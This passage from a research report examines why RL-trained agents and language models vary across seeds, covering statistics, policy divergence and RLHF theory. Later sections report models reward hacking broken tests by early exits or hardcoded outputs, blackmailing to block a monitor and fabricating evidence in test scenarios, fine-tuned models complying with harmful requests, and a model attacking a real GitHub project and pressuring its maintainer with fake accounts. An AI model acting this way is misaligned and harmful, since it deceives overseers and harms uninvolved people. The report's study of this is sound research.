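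where S is the number of seeds, M the number of maps and R the number of tests on each map. The seed–map variance arises because different agents find different maps hard. More maps and more tests shrink the second and third terms, but only more training runs shrink the first.

The number of training runs needed to detect a difference also depends on the measure. About ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success rates. Many papers instead report whether each agent "acquired" the task, meaning that it crossed a threshold during training. An agent close to the threshold can pass one test and fail the next without having changed. On this yes-or-no measure, test noise made up 76% of the variance between training runs, and detecting the same gap would have taken about 100 pairs.

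Faster simulation has made larger experiments practical for some tasks. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a simulator for safety research that trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable older simulators. They found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and chose ten for most experiments. Ten may still be too few to catch rare failures. In PuddleWorld, where about one DQN agent in 20 performs very badly, Patterson and colleagues needed about 30 training runs to estimate average performance accurately.

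### Summarising results across many tasks

Researchers usually test an algorithm on a whole set of tasks, which multiplies the computation needed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that training five agents on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of GPU time. To find out what researchers could reliably conclude from three to ten training runs per game, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games. They then drew small samples from the results to see what a researcher with fewer runs would have reported.

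Papers on these games usually reported the median score across games, which varied so much between training runs that a precise estimate needed 50 to 100 runs per game. Some published rankings were probably wrong. For example, published medians put the algorithm OTR ahead of another, DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better.

The mean and median are the common summaries of scores across games, but a few games with very high scores can dominate the mean, and an algorithm can score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all games and training runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the scores 5, 80, 82, 84, 86, 88, 90 and 95, the interquartile mean is the average of the middle four, or 85, while the ordinary mean is about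 76.

One recommended way to measure the uncertainty in a summary score is the bootstrap, which estimates how much the score would change with a different set of training runs. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the existing scores, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The stratified version draws separately within each game, so every game keeps the same weight. These intervals were reliable with ten training runs per game but too narrow with three.

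Applying these methods to earlier papers weakened many claims of progress. The algorithm UCB-DrAC, for example, had only a 40–50% chance of outscoring PLR on a game chosen at random from the 16 in the Procgen set, although its developers had claimed an improvement. For several other published improvements, the chance was 50–70%.

The interquartile mean is less suitable when failures matter. If the lowest of the eight scores above had been −1,000 instead of 5, the interquartile mean would still be 85. Patterson and colleagues therefore object to using it on a single task. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, some of their DQN agents flew away, and discarding such agents would hide a real fault in the algorithm. The researchers consider the measure most useful across many tasks, where a few trivial or impossible ones can distort the average.

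One suggested way to predict how the next training run will perform is a tolerance interval, a range that contains the returns of a chosen share of all the agents an algorithm could produce, such as 90%, with a chosen level of confidence. Unlike a confidence interval for the average, it does not shrink towards zero as researchers train more agents, because the agents themselves differ. It also needs a lot of data. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, a researcher needs 46 training runs to be 95% confident that at least 90% of agents lie between the lowest and highest returns observed.

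### Why the best of several training runs misleads

A developer who trains ten agents and keeps the one with the highest score will often find that it scores lower when tested again. Suppose all ten have a true success rate of 50% and the developer tests each on 100 attempts. Chance alone moves each result by about 5 percentage points, so the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. On a second test, that agent would usually score around 50%.

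If the agents really differ, the best scorer's result reflects both ability and luck. Suppose that true success rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that test noise also has a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of ten agents will then score about 61% on average, but its true success rate will be about 55%. Retesting that agent will show the lower figure, which is the one that matters to anyone who will use it. The training procedure produces agents that average 50%, and the developer can only learn this from the other nine agents or from new training runs.

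Clary and colleagues point out that choosing an agent by its highest single score tends to favour the one with the most variable scores, even if another agent is better on average.

Researchers have introduced this bias in several ways. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* found a search for the best seed in some of the code it examined. Henderson and colleagues found papers that reported only the top few of their training runs. Other papers reported the highest score an agent reached at any point in training, instead of its score at the end. Agarwal and colleagues found that an algorithm called CURL had appeared better than another, DER, because CURL's developers used a similar rule. When Agarwal and colleagues applied that rule to DER, it scored far above CURL's published results.

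The bias from selecting the best performer is sometimes small. *RLDISCOVER* selected the best of many algorithms for each of nine tasks. When these algorithms were tested again, their scores fell on seven tasks, by at most 0.071 on the system's own scale, and rose on the other two.

A common remedy is to choose an algorithm's settings with one group of seeds and measure its performance with another. Patterson and colleagues call this a reasonable place to start, but warn that the second stage cannot correct a bad choice in the first. For example, a researcher who chose settings with ten seeds and tested them with 100 would get a precise estimate of how those settings perform, even if luck in the first stage had made them look better than the best settings.

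*WATERFALL* (2026) describes a system that designs rewards and judges the resulting agents' behaviour by showing videos of them to a model that can interpret images. The system trains five or ten agents for each reward and chooses the video of the agent whose return is closest to the median, to avoid judging a reward by its luckiest agent. The median agent alone does not show how much the others differ from it.

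### Equal returns, different behaviour

A high return does not show how an agent earned it. In Swimmer, a simulated robot is supposed to swim, but it can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Henderson and colleagues noticed that such an agent's learning curve looks like successful training and that only a video reveals the problem. They recommend publishing videos as well as returns.

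Watching videos is slow, so researchers also need a numerical measure of how differently two agents behave. Hussing and colleagues use the average pairwise policy divergence:

average over pairs of agents of [average over visited states of D(policy of agent i, policy of agent j)].

Here D measures how far apart the two agents' action probabilities are in one state. In the experiments, D is the average of the KL divergence from i to j and from j to i. To calculate the measure, the researchers train ten agents with different seeds, record the states that all ten visit in test episodes, compare the policies in those states, and average the results over all 45 pairs.

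The divergence measure uses only visited states because agents can disagree in situations they never reach, and this disagreement has no effect on what they do. However, each algorithm has its own set of visited states, so a comparison between two algorithms is not entirely like for like. Divergence should also be considered alongside return, because agents that all ignored their surroundings and acted at random would have a divergence of zero.

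KL divergence has a further weakness when actions are continuous, such as the force applied to a joint. A policy for such a task usually gives an average action and a standard deviation around it. If two policies have the same standard deviation, their KL divergence is

(difference between their average actions)² / (2 × standard deviation²).

If the average actions of two policies differ by 0.2, the divergence between them is 50 when both have a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.5 when both have a standard deviation of 0.2. The divergence is lower in the second case because the policies are more random, though their average actions are just as far apart.

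Hussing and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the agents' actions at each step and added it up over 100 steps. This distance does not automatically fall when policies become more random. On the cheetah task, they also compared trajectories, the sequences of states the agents passed through. Comparing trajectories shows how small differences in action build up, for example into a different gait. However, two agents with the same gait can have distant trajectories if one is half a stride ahead. The three measures are therefore most convincing when they agree.

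### Making training runs agree

Some theoretical work aims to eliminate the differences between training runs. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, call an algorithm replicable if two executions with the same seed but different data from the environment produce identical policies with high probability. They achieve this by rounding estimates to a grid whose starting point is determined by the seed. If two runs estimate the same quantity as 0.52 and 0.54, and the grid has a spacing of 0.2, the rounded values will differ for only 10% of seeds. Rounding moves each estimate by at most 0.1. A coarser grid would make agreement more likely but the estimates less accurate.

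The proofs cover tasks in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. They don't cover the neural networks that most agents use. The definition also keeps the seed fixed, so it accounts for chance in the environment but allows different seeds to produce different policies.

Hussing and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce differences between seeds by raising the temperature. This pulls every policy towards choosing all actions equally often, and so brings the policies closer to one another. Forkel and colleagues closed the cross-play gap in Hanabi with a related idea, an entropy bonus.

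The main theorem uses the earlier limit on KL divergence to set the temperature. Let d be the largest difference between two agents' value estimates in a state. If both agents use a temperature of d/κ, for some positive κ, the KL divergence between their policies in that state is at most 2κ.

The proof starts from the definition of KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two agents' probabilities for an action. This logarithm has two parts:

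- The difference between the two value estimates, divided by the temperature. The difference is at most d, so this part is at most κ.
- The difference between the totals that each agent divides by to make its probabilities add up to 1. Each term in one total is within a factor of e^κ of the matching term in the other, so this part is also at most κ.

For the two agents in the earlier example, whose estimates of 1.0 and 0.9 were swapped, the largest disagreement is 0.1.

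| κ | Temperature | First agent takes action 1 | Second agent takes action 1 | KL divergence | Limit (2κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 10.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 52% | 48% | 0.005 | 0.2 |

The agents come to agree because both choose among the actions with nearly equal probability. This lowers the return unless the actions are equally good. A second theorem shows that if two agents always use the same temperature as each other, their disagreement shrinks with every update. The temperature can therefore be lowered during training, so that both agents end up close to the best possible values.

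### Estimating disagreement from one training run

In practice, an agent has no access to the value estimates of agents from other training runs. However, many algorithms already train two critics, networks that estimate the value of actions, to help prevent overestimates. Hussing and colleagues' method, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), uses the disagreement between these two critics as a sign of how much separate training runs would disagree.

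In each state, QED works as follows:

1. It samples eight actions from the current policy and measures how far apart the two critics' estimates are for each one.
2. It combines the eight gaps into an average that gives more weight to large ones. Taking only the largest gap would put too much weight on unusual actions, for which critics are often unreliable.
3. It divides the result by the number of action dimensions and by a setting called k, to get a temperature. A smaller k gives a higher temperature and more similar policies.
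4. It keeps the temperature between a lower limit, which is the temperature the original algorithm would have used, and a fixed upper limit.

When the critics agree, training proceeds as it would have without QED.

To check the substitute, the researchers compared the gap between critics early in training with the disagreement between separate training runs. Across 18 tasks, the gap explained 77% of the variance in disagreement. This is good evidence that the critics can identify tasks on which training runs will disagree, but weaker evidence that they can identify the right states within a task, which is how QED uses them. Because both critics learn from the same data, they may also miss disagreements caused by differences in separate agents' experiences.

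A high temperature can also lead an agent to try actions that its training data doesn't cover, and its critics may overestimate their value. In a simple demonstration, actions could range from −5 to 5 and the best ones were near −2 and 2, but the training data covered only actions between −3 and 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent learned to act near −2. At 0.15, it tried many actions outside the data, its critics overestimated them, and its behaviour drifted away from what the real reward favoured. Hussing and colleagues therefore tested QED on two algorithms that limit such errors. SAC-LN keeps the critics' estimates from growing out of control, and MAD-SAC also trains the critics on data from a learned model of the environment.

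### What QED achieved and what it cost

The experiments covered 18 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds for each method. QED reduced the average pairwise divergence about a hundredfold with both algorithms, and a well-chosen k achieved this without lowering the return. The distance between actions also fell considerably, so the lower divergence did not come only from more random policies. On the cheetah task, where ordinary training had produced three different gaits, all three QED agents that the researchers filmed started with the same wide jump.

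More similar behaviour led to more similar returns for only one of the algorithms, MAD-SAC, whose variation in return fell by up to half. Hussing and colleagues measured this variation by the width of the confidence interval for the interquartile mean. That mean leaves out the best and worst quarters of the scores, so the measure may not reflect rare failures. SAC-LN showed no such reduction. When its return fell, it was often because a few unstable training runs failed to learn, rather than because every run did slightly worse.

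At the strongest setting, which gave the lowest divergence, MAD-SAC lost about 5% of its return and SAC-LN more than 10%. Agents also needed more experience to learn, because the temperature stays high until the critics' estimates agree, which can take a long time. A fixed high temperature is a simpler way to make policies similar, but at the same low divergence its average return was about 7% below QED's.

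However, QED improved the return on one difficult hopping task, probably because the higher temperature made agents explore more. All ten training runs reached the same performance when k was 0.2.

The researchers recommend starting with the largest k that clearly reduces divergence, and lowering it only if consistency matters more than training time. Even then, agents may not behave alike for long. On tasks with many joints, divergence often stayed above 1, which the researchers consider an important threshold for similar behaviour over many steps. They tested QED only on simulated bodies with continuous actions, so it is unclear how well it would work elsewhere.

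### When variety is worth keeping

Consistency is most valuable when developers use one agent to draw conclusions about another, such as when they retrain an agent to judge a new reward. If they test one agent for safety and release a retrained version, they need the two to behave alike. Hussing and colleagues add that users may notice changes in tone or helpfulness when a company retrains a language model. Agents that are trained separately and then have to cooperate also benefit from shared habits.

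They leave open when variety should remain, since many tasks have several good strategies. A developer who can test agents well may want to keep some variety, to have different agents to choose from. In the earlier example, the best-scoring of ten agents had a true success rate of about 55%, compared with an average of 50%. If all ten had been identical, choosing between them would have gained nothing. Choosing by test score helps only if the test measures what the developer cares about. In Swimmer, the agent with the highest return could be one that flails.

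Variety can also protect against shared mistakes. Suppose an operator has two agents that each fail on 10% of tasks, and the second takes over whenever the first fails. If their failures are independent, both will fail on only 1% of tasks. If they follow the same policy and fail on the same tasks, the second agent adds nothing. For real agents, the rate at which both fail will usually be between 1% and 10%, because some tasks are hard for every strategy.

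## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning vary in the same way?

Language models also vary between training runs, but they have less room to vary than agents that start from random weights. Each run begins with a model that can already write, and RLHF penalises moving away from that starting model. In theory, this penalty leaves only one best policy for a given reward model. Runs still differ because separately trained reward models disagree and training stops before reaching the best policy. When researchers have repeated reinforcement learning with new seeds, accuracy has usually changed little, while some unrewarded behaviour has changed much more.

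### One best policy in theory

RLHF maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from a known formula for the policy that does this best:

probability of an answer = reference probability × e^(score / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to 1. A high score makes an answer more likely, and the effect is stronger when β is small.

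A little algebra shows why no other policy does as well. For any policy, the quantity that RLHF maximises equals

β × log Z − β × (KL divergence of that policy from the formula's policy).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so only one policy achieves the highest total. Under RLHF, that policy keeps the reference model's ratio of probabilities between two answers with equal scores, whereas the agent in the maze could use two equally short routes in any proportion without changing its reward.

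However, the optimum depends heavily on the reward model. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. One reward model scores the first answer 0.1 higher, and another scores the second answer 0.1 higher. If β is 0.05, the gap divided by β is 2, so training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e², or about 7.4. The first answer's probability ends at 88% with the first reward model and 12% with the second.

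The two reward models predict almost the same human preferences. With a gap of 0.1, one predicts that a person would prefer the first answer about 52.5% of the time, and the other predicts 47.5%. Training turns this small difference into opposite habits. With a β of 0.5, the trained model would give the first answer 55% or 45% of the time, depending on the reward model.

The formula does not determine what the model does with prompts outside the RLHF training set, because RLHF averages only over the prompts in that set. Some developers also set β to zero, especially when they train on problems with checkable answers. The training objective then does not favour any one of several equally good answers, as in the maze.

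When β is positive, two models with the same reference model can differ on the training prompts only if their reward models differ or training has not reached the optimum. A single model at the optimum would still give varied answers, because software samples each answer from the policy's probabilities.

### Reward models that agree until training begins

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ when only their seeds change. They pretrained the language model T5 on a large body of text five times, each with a different seed. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing summaries that stay true to the source. They repeated the experiment at three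 model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like that used to train them. At the largest size, they matched people's judgements of which of two Reddit summaries was better 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Eisenstein and colleagues then had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt and used each reward model to select the best one. On the Reddit and conversation tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds selected different answers more than half the time, at every size. Random choices would have differed 94% of the time, so the reward models still had much in common.

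Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more. They also tended to overrate each other's top-scoring answers, while reward models with other pretraining seeds gave those answers clearly lower scores. A developer who repeats only the fine-tuning will therefore underestimate how much reward models can differ.

RLHF increases the disagreement between reward models. A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but the language model keeps changing and begins to write answers unlike those in the set. On the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues found that pairs of reward models ranked the language model's answers less similarly as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The human comparisons do not determine how to score new kinds of answers, a problem called underspecification, so each language model ends up fitted to the quirks of its own reward model.

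Some differences between reward models do not change the optimum. The comparisons determine only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so one reward model might score every answer to a prompt 3 points higher than another does. The extra 3 points multiply e^(score / β) and Z by the same factor, which cancels. Researchers therefore learn more from comparing gaps or rankings than raw scores.

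### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. In the example with two answers, suppose both answers are equally good, but random error typically leads a reward model to score one 0.1 higher than the other. The average of five such models would typically be off by 0.1/√5, or about 0.045. If two language models were trained on separate groups of five, one might then give the first answer 71% of the time and the other 29%, instead of 88% and 12%.

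Eisenstein and colleagues tested groups of five reward models, known as ensembles. They combined the five scores in several ways, such as taking the median, or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean to penalise answers whose scores varied more between members. Ensembles led to better answers than single reward models, as scored by a larger reward model. Ensembles whose members were pretrained with different random seeds worked best, but pretraining every member separately takes a lot of compute.

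The ensembles could not correct mistakes that all their members shared. Language models trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Models trained to be helpful overused a few formulaic answer formats. Every training run can learn to exploit a shared mistake, which makes the runs more alike, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the reward is right.

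Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyse these findings mathematically. If a reward model scores an answer too high, the optimal policy multiplies that answer's odds by e^(error / β). With a β of 0.05, an error of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, and an error of 0.2 multiplies them by 55. They prove that the resulting loss in true reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

They also prove that an ensemble's result approaches that of a perfect reward model as the ensemble grows, if its members' errors average out to zero. Adding members does not remove an error that they all share. A developer can't detect a shared error by looking at the ensemble alone, because the members will agree with one another.

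### Training that stops short of the optimum

The same theory gives a way to measure how far a training run falls short. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the average score at the optimum exceeds the reference model's by

β × (KL divergence of the optimum from the reference + KL divergence of the reference from the optimum).

If the preferred answer in the two-answer example scores 0.1 and the other scores 0, the formula gives a gain of 0.05 × (0.33 + 0.43), or about 0.038. This matches the rise in the average score from 0.050 to 0.088. Developers can estimate this gain before training, using only the reference model's answers and their scores.

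The researchers compared the theoretical limit with real results on a safety task and a summarising task. Best-of-N, which samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to the limit. Three common training algorithms, PPO (long the standard choice for RLHF), GRPO and DPO (which learns directly from human comparisons), did much worse for the same KL divergence. This shortfall means that training runs could end in different places, but it doesn't prove that they do, since every run might fall short in the same way.

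Experiments on writing style show how far from the optimum training can end. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models on mathematical text that included several sets of solved problems, each in its own recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 gave solutions in two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 gave them in ordinary language. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to school maths problems. The reward ignored the format, yet each model soon wrote almost everything in one format, usually within its first pass through the training problems.

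The formula for the optimum predicts a mixture instead. Suppose the reference model writes 60% of its answers in one format and 40% in another, and half the answers in each are correct. The optimum removes nearly all the wrong answers but keeps the correct ones in the same 60:40 ratio. Real training favoured one format much more strongly, probably because an early lead reinforces itself, as in simpler agents.

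Raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 kept some answers in ordinary language, with similar accuracy. Both values are small enough to rule out nearly every wrong answer at the optimum, so the two optima are almost identical. The difference in language must therefore come from the path that training took.

The pretraining data affected which answer format the model used after reinforcement learning. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues included TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in that data. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but it ended up using the TinyGSM format. With eight copies, the starting shares were similar, but the model ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 format, even though its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start. Its final accuracy was also lower than with four copies.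 Counting the formats before reinforcement learning would not have revealed which one the model would end up using.

Model size also affected the style: after pretraining on all three sets, a model with 150 million weights settled on TinyGSM's style, while one with a billion weights settled on ordinary language. Even small habits became fixed. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first mixed different quotation marks in its code comments, then came to use one kind consistently. These experiments varied the data, the model size and the penalty. They show that decisions made before reinforcement learning can determine a model's style, but not how often training the same starting model with two different seeds would produce different styles.

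### Does accuracy repeat while other behaviour drifts?

A reward for correct answers should pull every training run towards high accuracy and leave other behaviour free to vary. Several studies from 2026 allow a partial test of this idea.

In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with two billion weights to click on the right item in a screenshot. They repeated the reinforcement learning with three random seeds, starting from the same weights each time. Accuracy differed between runs by at most 0.9 percentage points on images like those in training, and by 0.6 and 0.4 points on two other tests. The model always gave its most probable answer, and testing one trained model three times gave identical scores, so the differences came from training.

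The single optimum of RLHF cannot explain this agreement, because that optimum depends on a KL penalty and Li Chen and colleagues used none. The models' common starting point is a more likely explanation. The researchers compared the three models only on accuracy, so the models may still have got different items wrong.

In *QLPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two models on maths problems using GRPO, with three seeds each. They rewarded only correct answers but also measured response length. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, with length in tokens.

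| Model | Measure | Before training | After training | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | Accuracy | 65.4% | 68.7% | 0.5 points |
| 7 billion weights | Answer length | 7,952 | 9,256 | 1,076 |
| 3 billion weights | Accuracy | 37.3% | 43.0% | 0.7 points |
| 3 billion weights | Answer length | 2,466 | 2,095 | 245 |

In the larger model, training raised accuracy by more than six times the standard deviation between seeds, but changed length by only 1.2 times its standard deviation. Someone who trained this model once could be fairly sure that accuracy had improved, but could easily misjudge how training affects length.

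However, length may be harder to reproduce than accuracy, whatever training aims for. Chen and colleagues also tested their own method, QLPO, which favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones when it selects examples for each update. QLPO shortened answers by 27% in the larger model and 49% in the smaller one. The standard deviation of length was then 12% of the average in the larger model and 17% in the smaller one, compared with about 12% for both under ordinary GRPO. Steering length did not make it more consistent, although QLPO does this only indirectly, without rewarding short answers themselves.

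The strongest sign of drift comes from *Why2Speak*, in which a model decides whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. The score that changed sign between seeds measures whether the model's decision depends on its written reasoning. It is the share of decisions that changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with neutral filler, minus the share that changed when they kept only the first half of the real reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, these shares were 40.3% and 27.7%, which gives a score of 0.126. A negative score means that more decisions changed with half the real reasoning than with filler.

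When the reward included a bonus for depending on the reasoning, all three scores were positive and varied less than with a reward for accuracy alone. We would expect this if rewarded behaviour is more consistent across seeds, but three seeds per reward are too few to be confident.

In *Why2Speak*, all the answers in about 15 of every 16 groups earned the same reward, so GRPO made no update from those groups. The models' behaviour drifted even though only a small part of the training data had any effect.

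### Supervised fine-tuning for comparison

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on fixed examples of good answers, so we might expect it to vary less between seeds than reinforcement learning. *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on one task, answering questions with a search tool, using models with three billion weights and five seeds per method. The standard deviation of average accuracy was 0.8 percentage points for each of two reinforcement-learning methods and 0.7 for a supervised one. Ma and colleagues say that supervised fine-tuning generally varies less between seeds, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

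Supervised fine-tuning can also give very different results from one seed to another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports accuracy scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 for three seeds. The model with the lowest score left out the requested final answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. It also scored about 20 points lower on logic problems. In another comparison from the same study, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the second model answered "unknown" instead.

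Here accuracy varied while the trained habit of reasoning in Greek repeated, the reverse of the pattern in reinforcement learning. A better generalisation may be that behaviour repeats when training acts on it directly. Reinforcement learning on maths problems does this to correctness, and the Greek training examples did it to the language of the reasoning. The results for length under QLPO suggest that this generalisation also has exceptions.

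A model's safety can change when developers fine-tune it for something else. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two small models on two datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. Earlier researchers had removed any questions about safety from both datasets. The study used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested every model with 440 harmful requests. In all four combinations, the fine-tuned models complied much more often than the original model.

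The size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, two models given the same amount of training on the same data complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. Some of this difference may come from random sampling while the models wrote their answers. Fraser and colleagues found that scores varied even when they tested a single fine-tuned model five times.

### Reward hacking and misalignment

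Seeds can also affect whether a model learns to cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama model on 103 coding problems. They had made the tests for each problem incorrect, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran, or by writing code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. Its instructions included hints about these tricks. Gaining high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

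Earlier work found that models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned more broadly, meaning they act harmfully or deceptively in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny tested for this with simulated scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to block the introduction of a monitoring system. In another, it could fabricate evidence against a colleague to gain more influence. They averaged ten measures into one misalignment score for each trained model.

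In some training runs, the model never learned to hack, and its misalignment did not rise. The models that did learn were hacking almost every time by the end of training, and their misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. That range excludes the models that never learned to hack, so it understates how much the outcome of training could vary.

GRPO helps explain why hacking became so complete. While only some answers in a group use a trick, they get higher rewards than the others and become more likely. Once every answer uses it, the updates almost stop, so nothing pushes the model back towards honest attempts.

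Jose and Stastny also tested whether earlier training could prevent the wider misalignment. They first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model's answers then favoured hacking, even when they were challenged. During reinforcement learning, hacking began within 10 to 15 updates in nearly every run. The resulting models scored from 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, higher than any of the hacking models trained without the documents. The model's answers before reinforcement learning were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards.

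Telling the model during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable was simpler and worked better, preventing most of the wider misalignment. Another group had found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models it tested, so the result may depend on the model or the training setup.

The effect of the documents is clear only because the researchers repeated the training. With one run of each kind, they might have compared scores of 0.36 and 0.37 and seen almost no effect, or 0.25 and 0.55 and seen a large one. They had five runs without the documents and four with them. The nine scores can be split into groups of these sizes in 126 ways, and only the actual split puts all the highest scores together. This gives a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs.

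### What three to five seeds can show

A standard deviation estimated from three seeds is very imprecise. If results follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the measured value to six times it. Chen and colleagues report a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.5 points for their larger model, so the true value could be as high as 3 points. With five seeds, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value.

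Rare faults are also easy to miss. If one training run in five produced a seriously faulty model, five runs would all look fine 33% of the time. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* calculates that confirming its largest effect on accuracy, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method, and confirming one of 3.2 points would take about 40, but the project's budget allowed for neither.

Most of these experiments repeated only the last stage of training. The small differences in accuracy are therefore more relevant to a developer who repeats reinforcement learning on the same starting model than to one who builds a new version from scratch.

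The training was also short. Jose and Stastny used 24 updates, the main experiments in *Why2Speak* used 150, and Ma and colleagues used 200. More updates could make the models less alike, or more alike if they all approached the same optimum.

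## Why does one trained agent act differently in different situations?

A trained agent acts differently in different situations because its policy determines its actions from what it observes. Developers want most of this variation, but an agent may also react to irrelevant details or ignore important ones. Reward shapes behaviour only in the situations that come up in training. In other situations, an agent may follow cues that merely happened to accompany reward during training.

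### Wanted and unwanted dependence on context

For an agent built on a language model, the observation is the whole prompt, including the agent's own earlier outputs, so its past behaviour is part of the situation it responds to.

An agent should act differently when its instructions differ. For example, the models that Chirra and colleagues tested wrote more compatible programs when told to expect unfamiliar partners. But agents can also respond to differences that shouldn't matter, as when the customer-service agent can cancel a "subscription" but not the same thing called a "plan". Researchers score this unwanted sensitivity as one part of reliability.

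To show that a cue changes an agent's behaviour, researchers have to alter the cue, keep everything else the same, and compare how often the agent takes a given action. Comparing attempts where the agent's output happens to mention the cue with attempts where it doesn't gives weaker evidence, because something else may explain both the mention and the action. Researchers also need many attempts to detect small effects, because with only 25, the standard error of an observed rate can be as high as 10 percentage points.

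### What the reward leaves open

What training maximises is an average:

sum over training situations of [how often the situation occurs × the policy's return in it].

Situations that never occur in training do not count towards the average reward that training maximises, so maximising it does not fully determine how the agent behaves in them. Even if an agent performs perfectly in training, we therefore cannot tell from that performance which cues it relies on.

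The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character crosses a level full of obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they usually went past the coin to the end of the level.

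During training, "go to the coin" and "go to the far right" earned the same reward on every level. Langosco and colleagues then changed only the coin's position, so the agents must have learned to rely on where the coin used to be. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what the designers rewarded. "Goal" here describes a pattern in behaviour and does not imply that the agent wants anything.

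In a second game, agents needed keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key worked well. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made the CoinRun failure much rarer. If the coin is moved in 2% of levels, an agent that always heads right can lose up to 2% of its reward, which gives training something to correct. However, developers have to know which cue to vary, and this is much harder for a language model because its prompt can contain any text.

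### The attack on a real programmer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off their cyber safety filters, and did not tell them to avoid the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 attempts.

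In the most serious attempt, Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people use. It submitted a malicious change to a real project on the code-sharing site GitHub and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, but Mythos 5 called them a "persona". AISI (2026) concluded that the attempt caused no real-world harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty.

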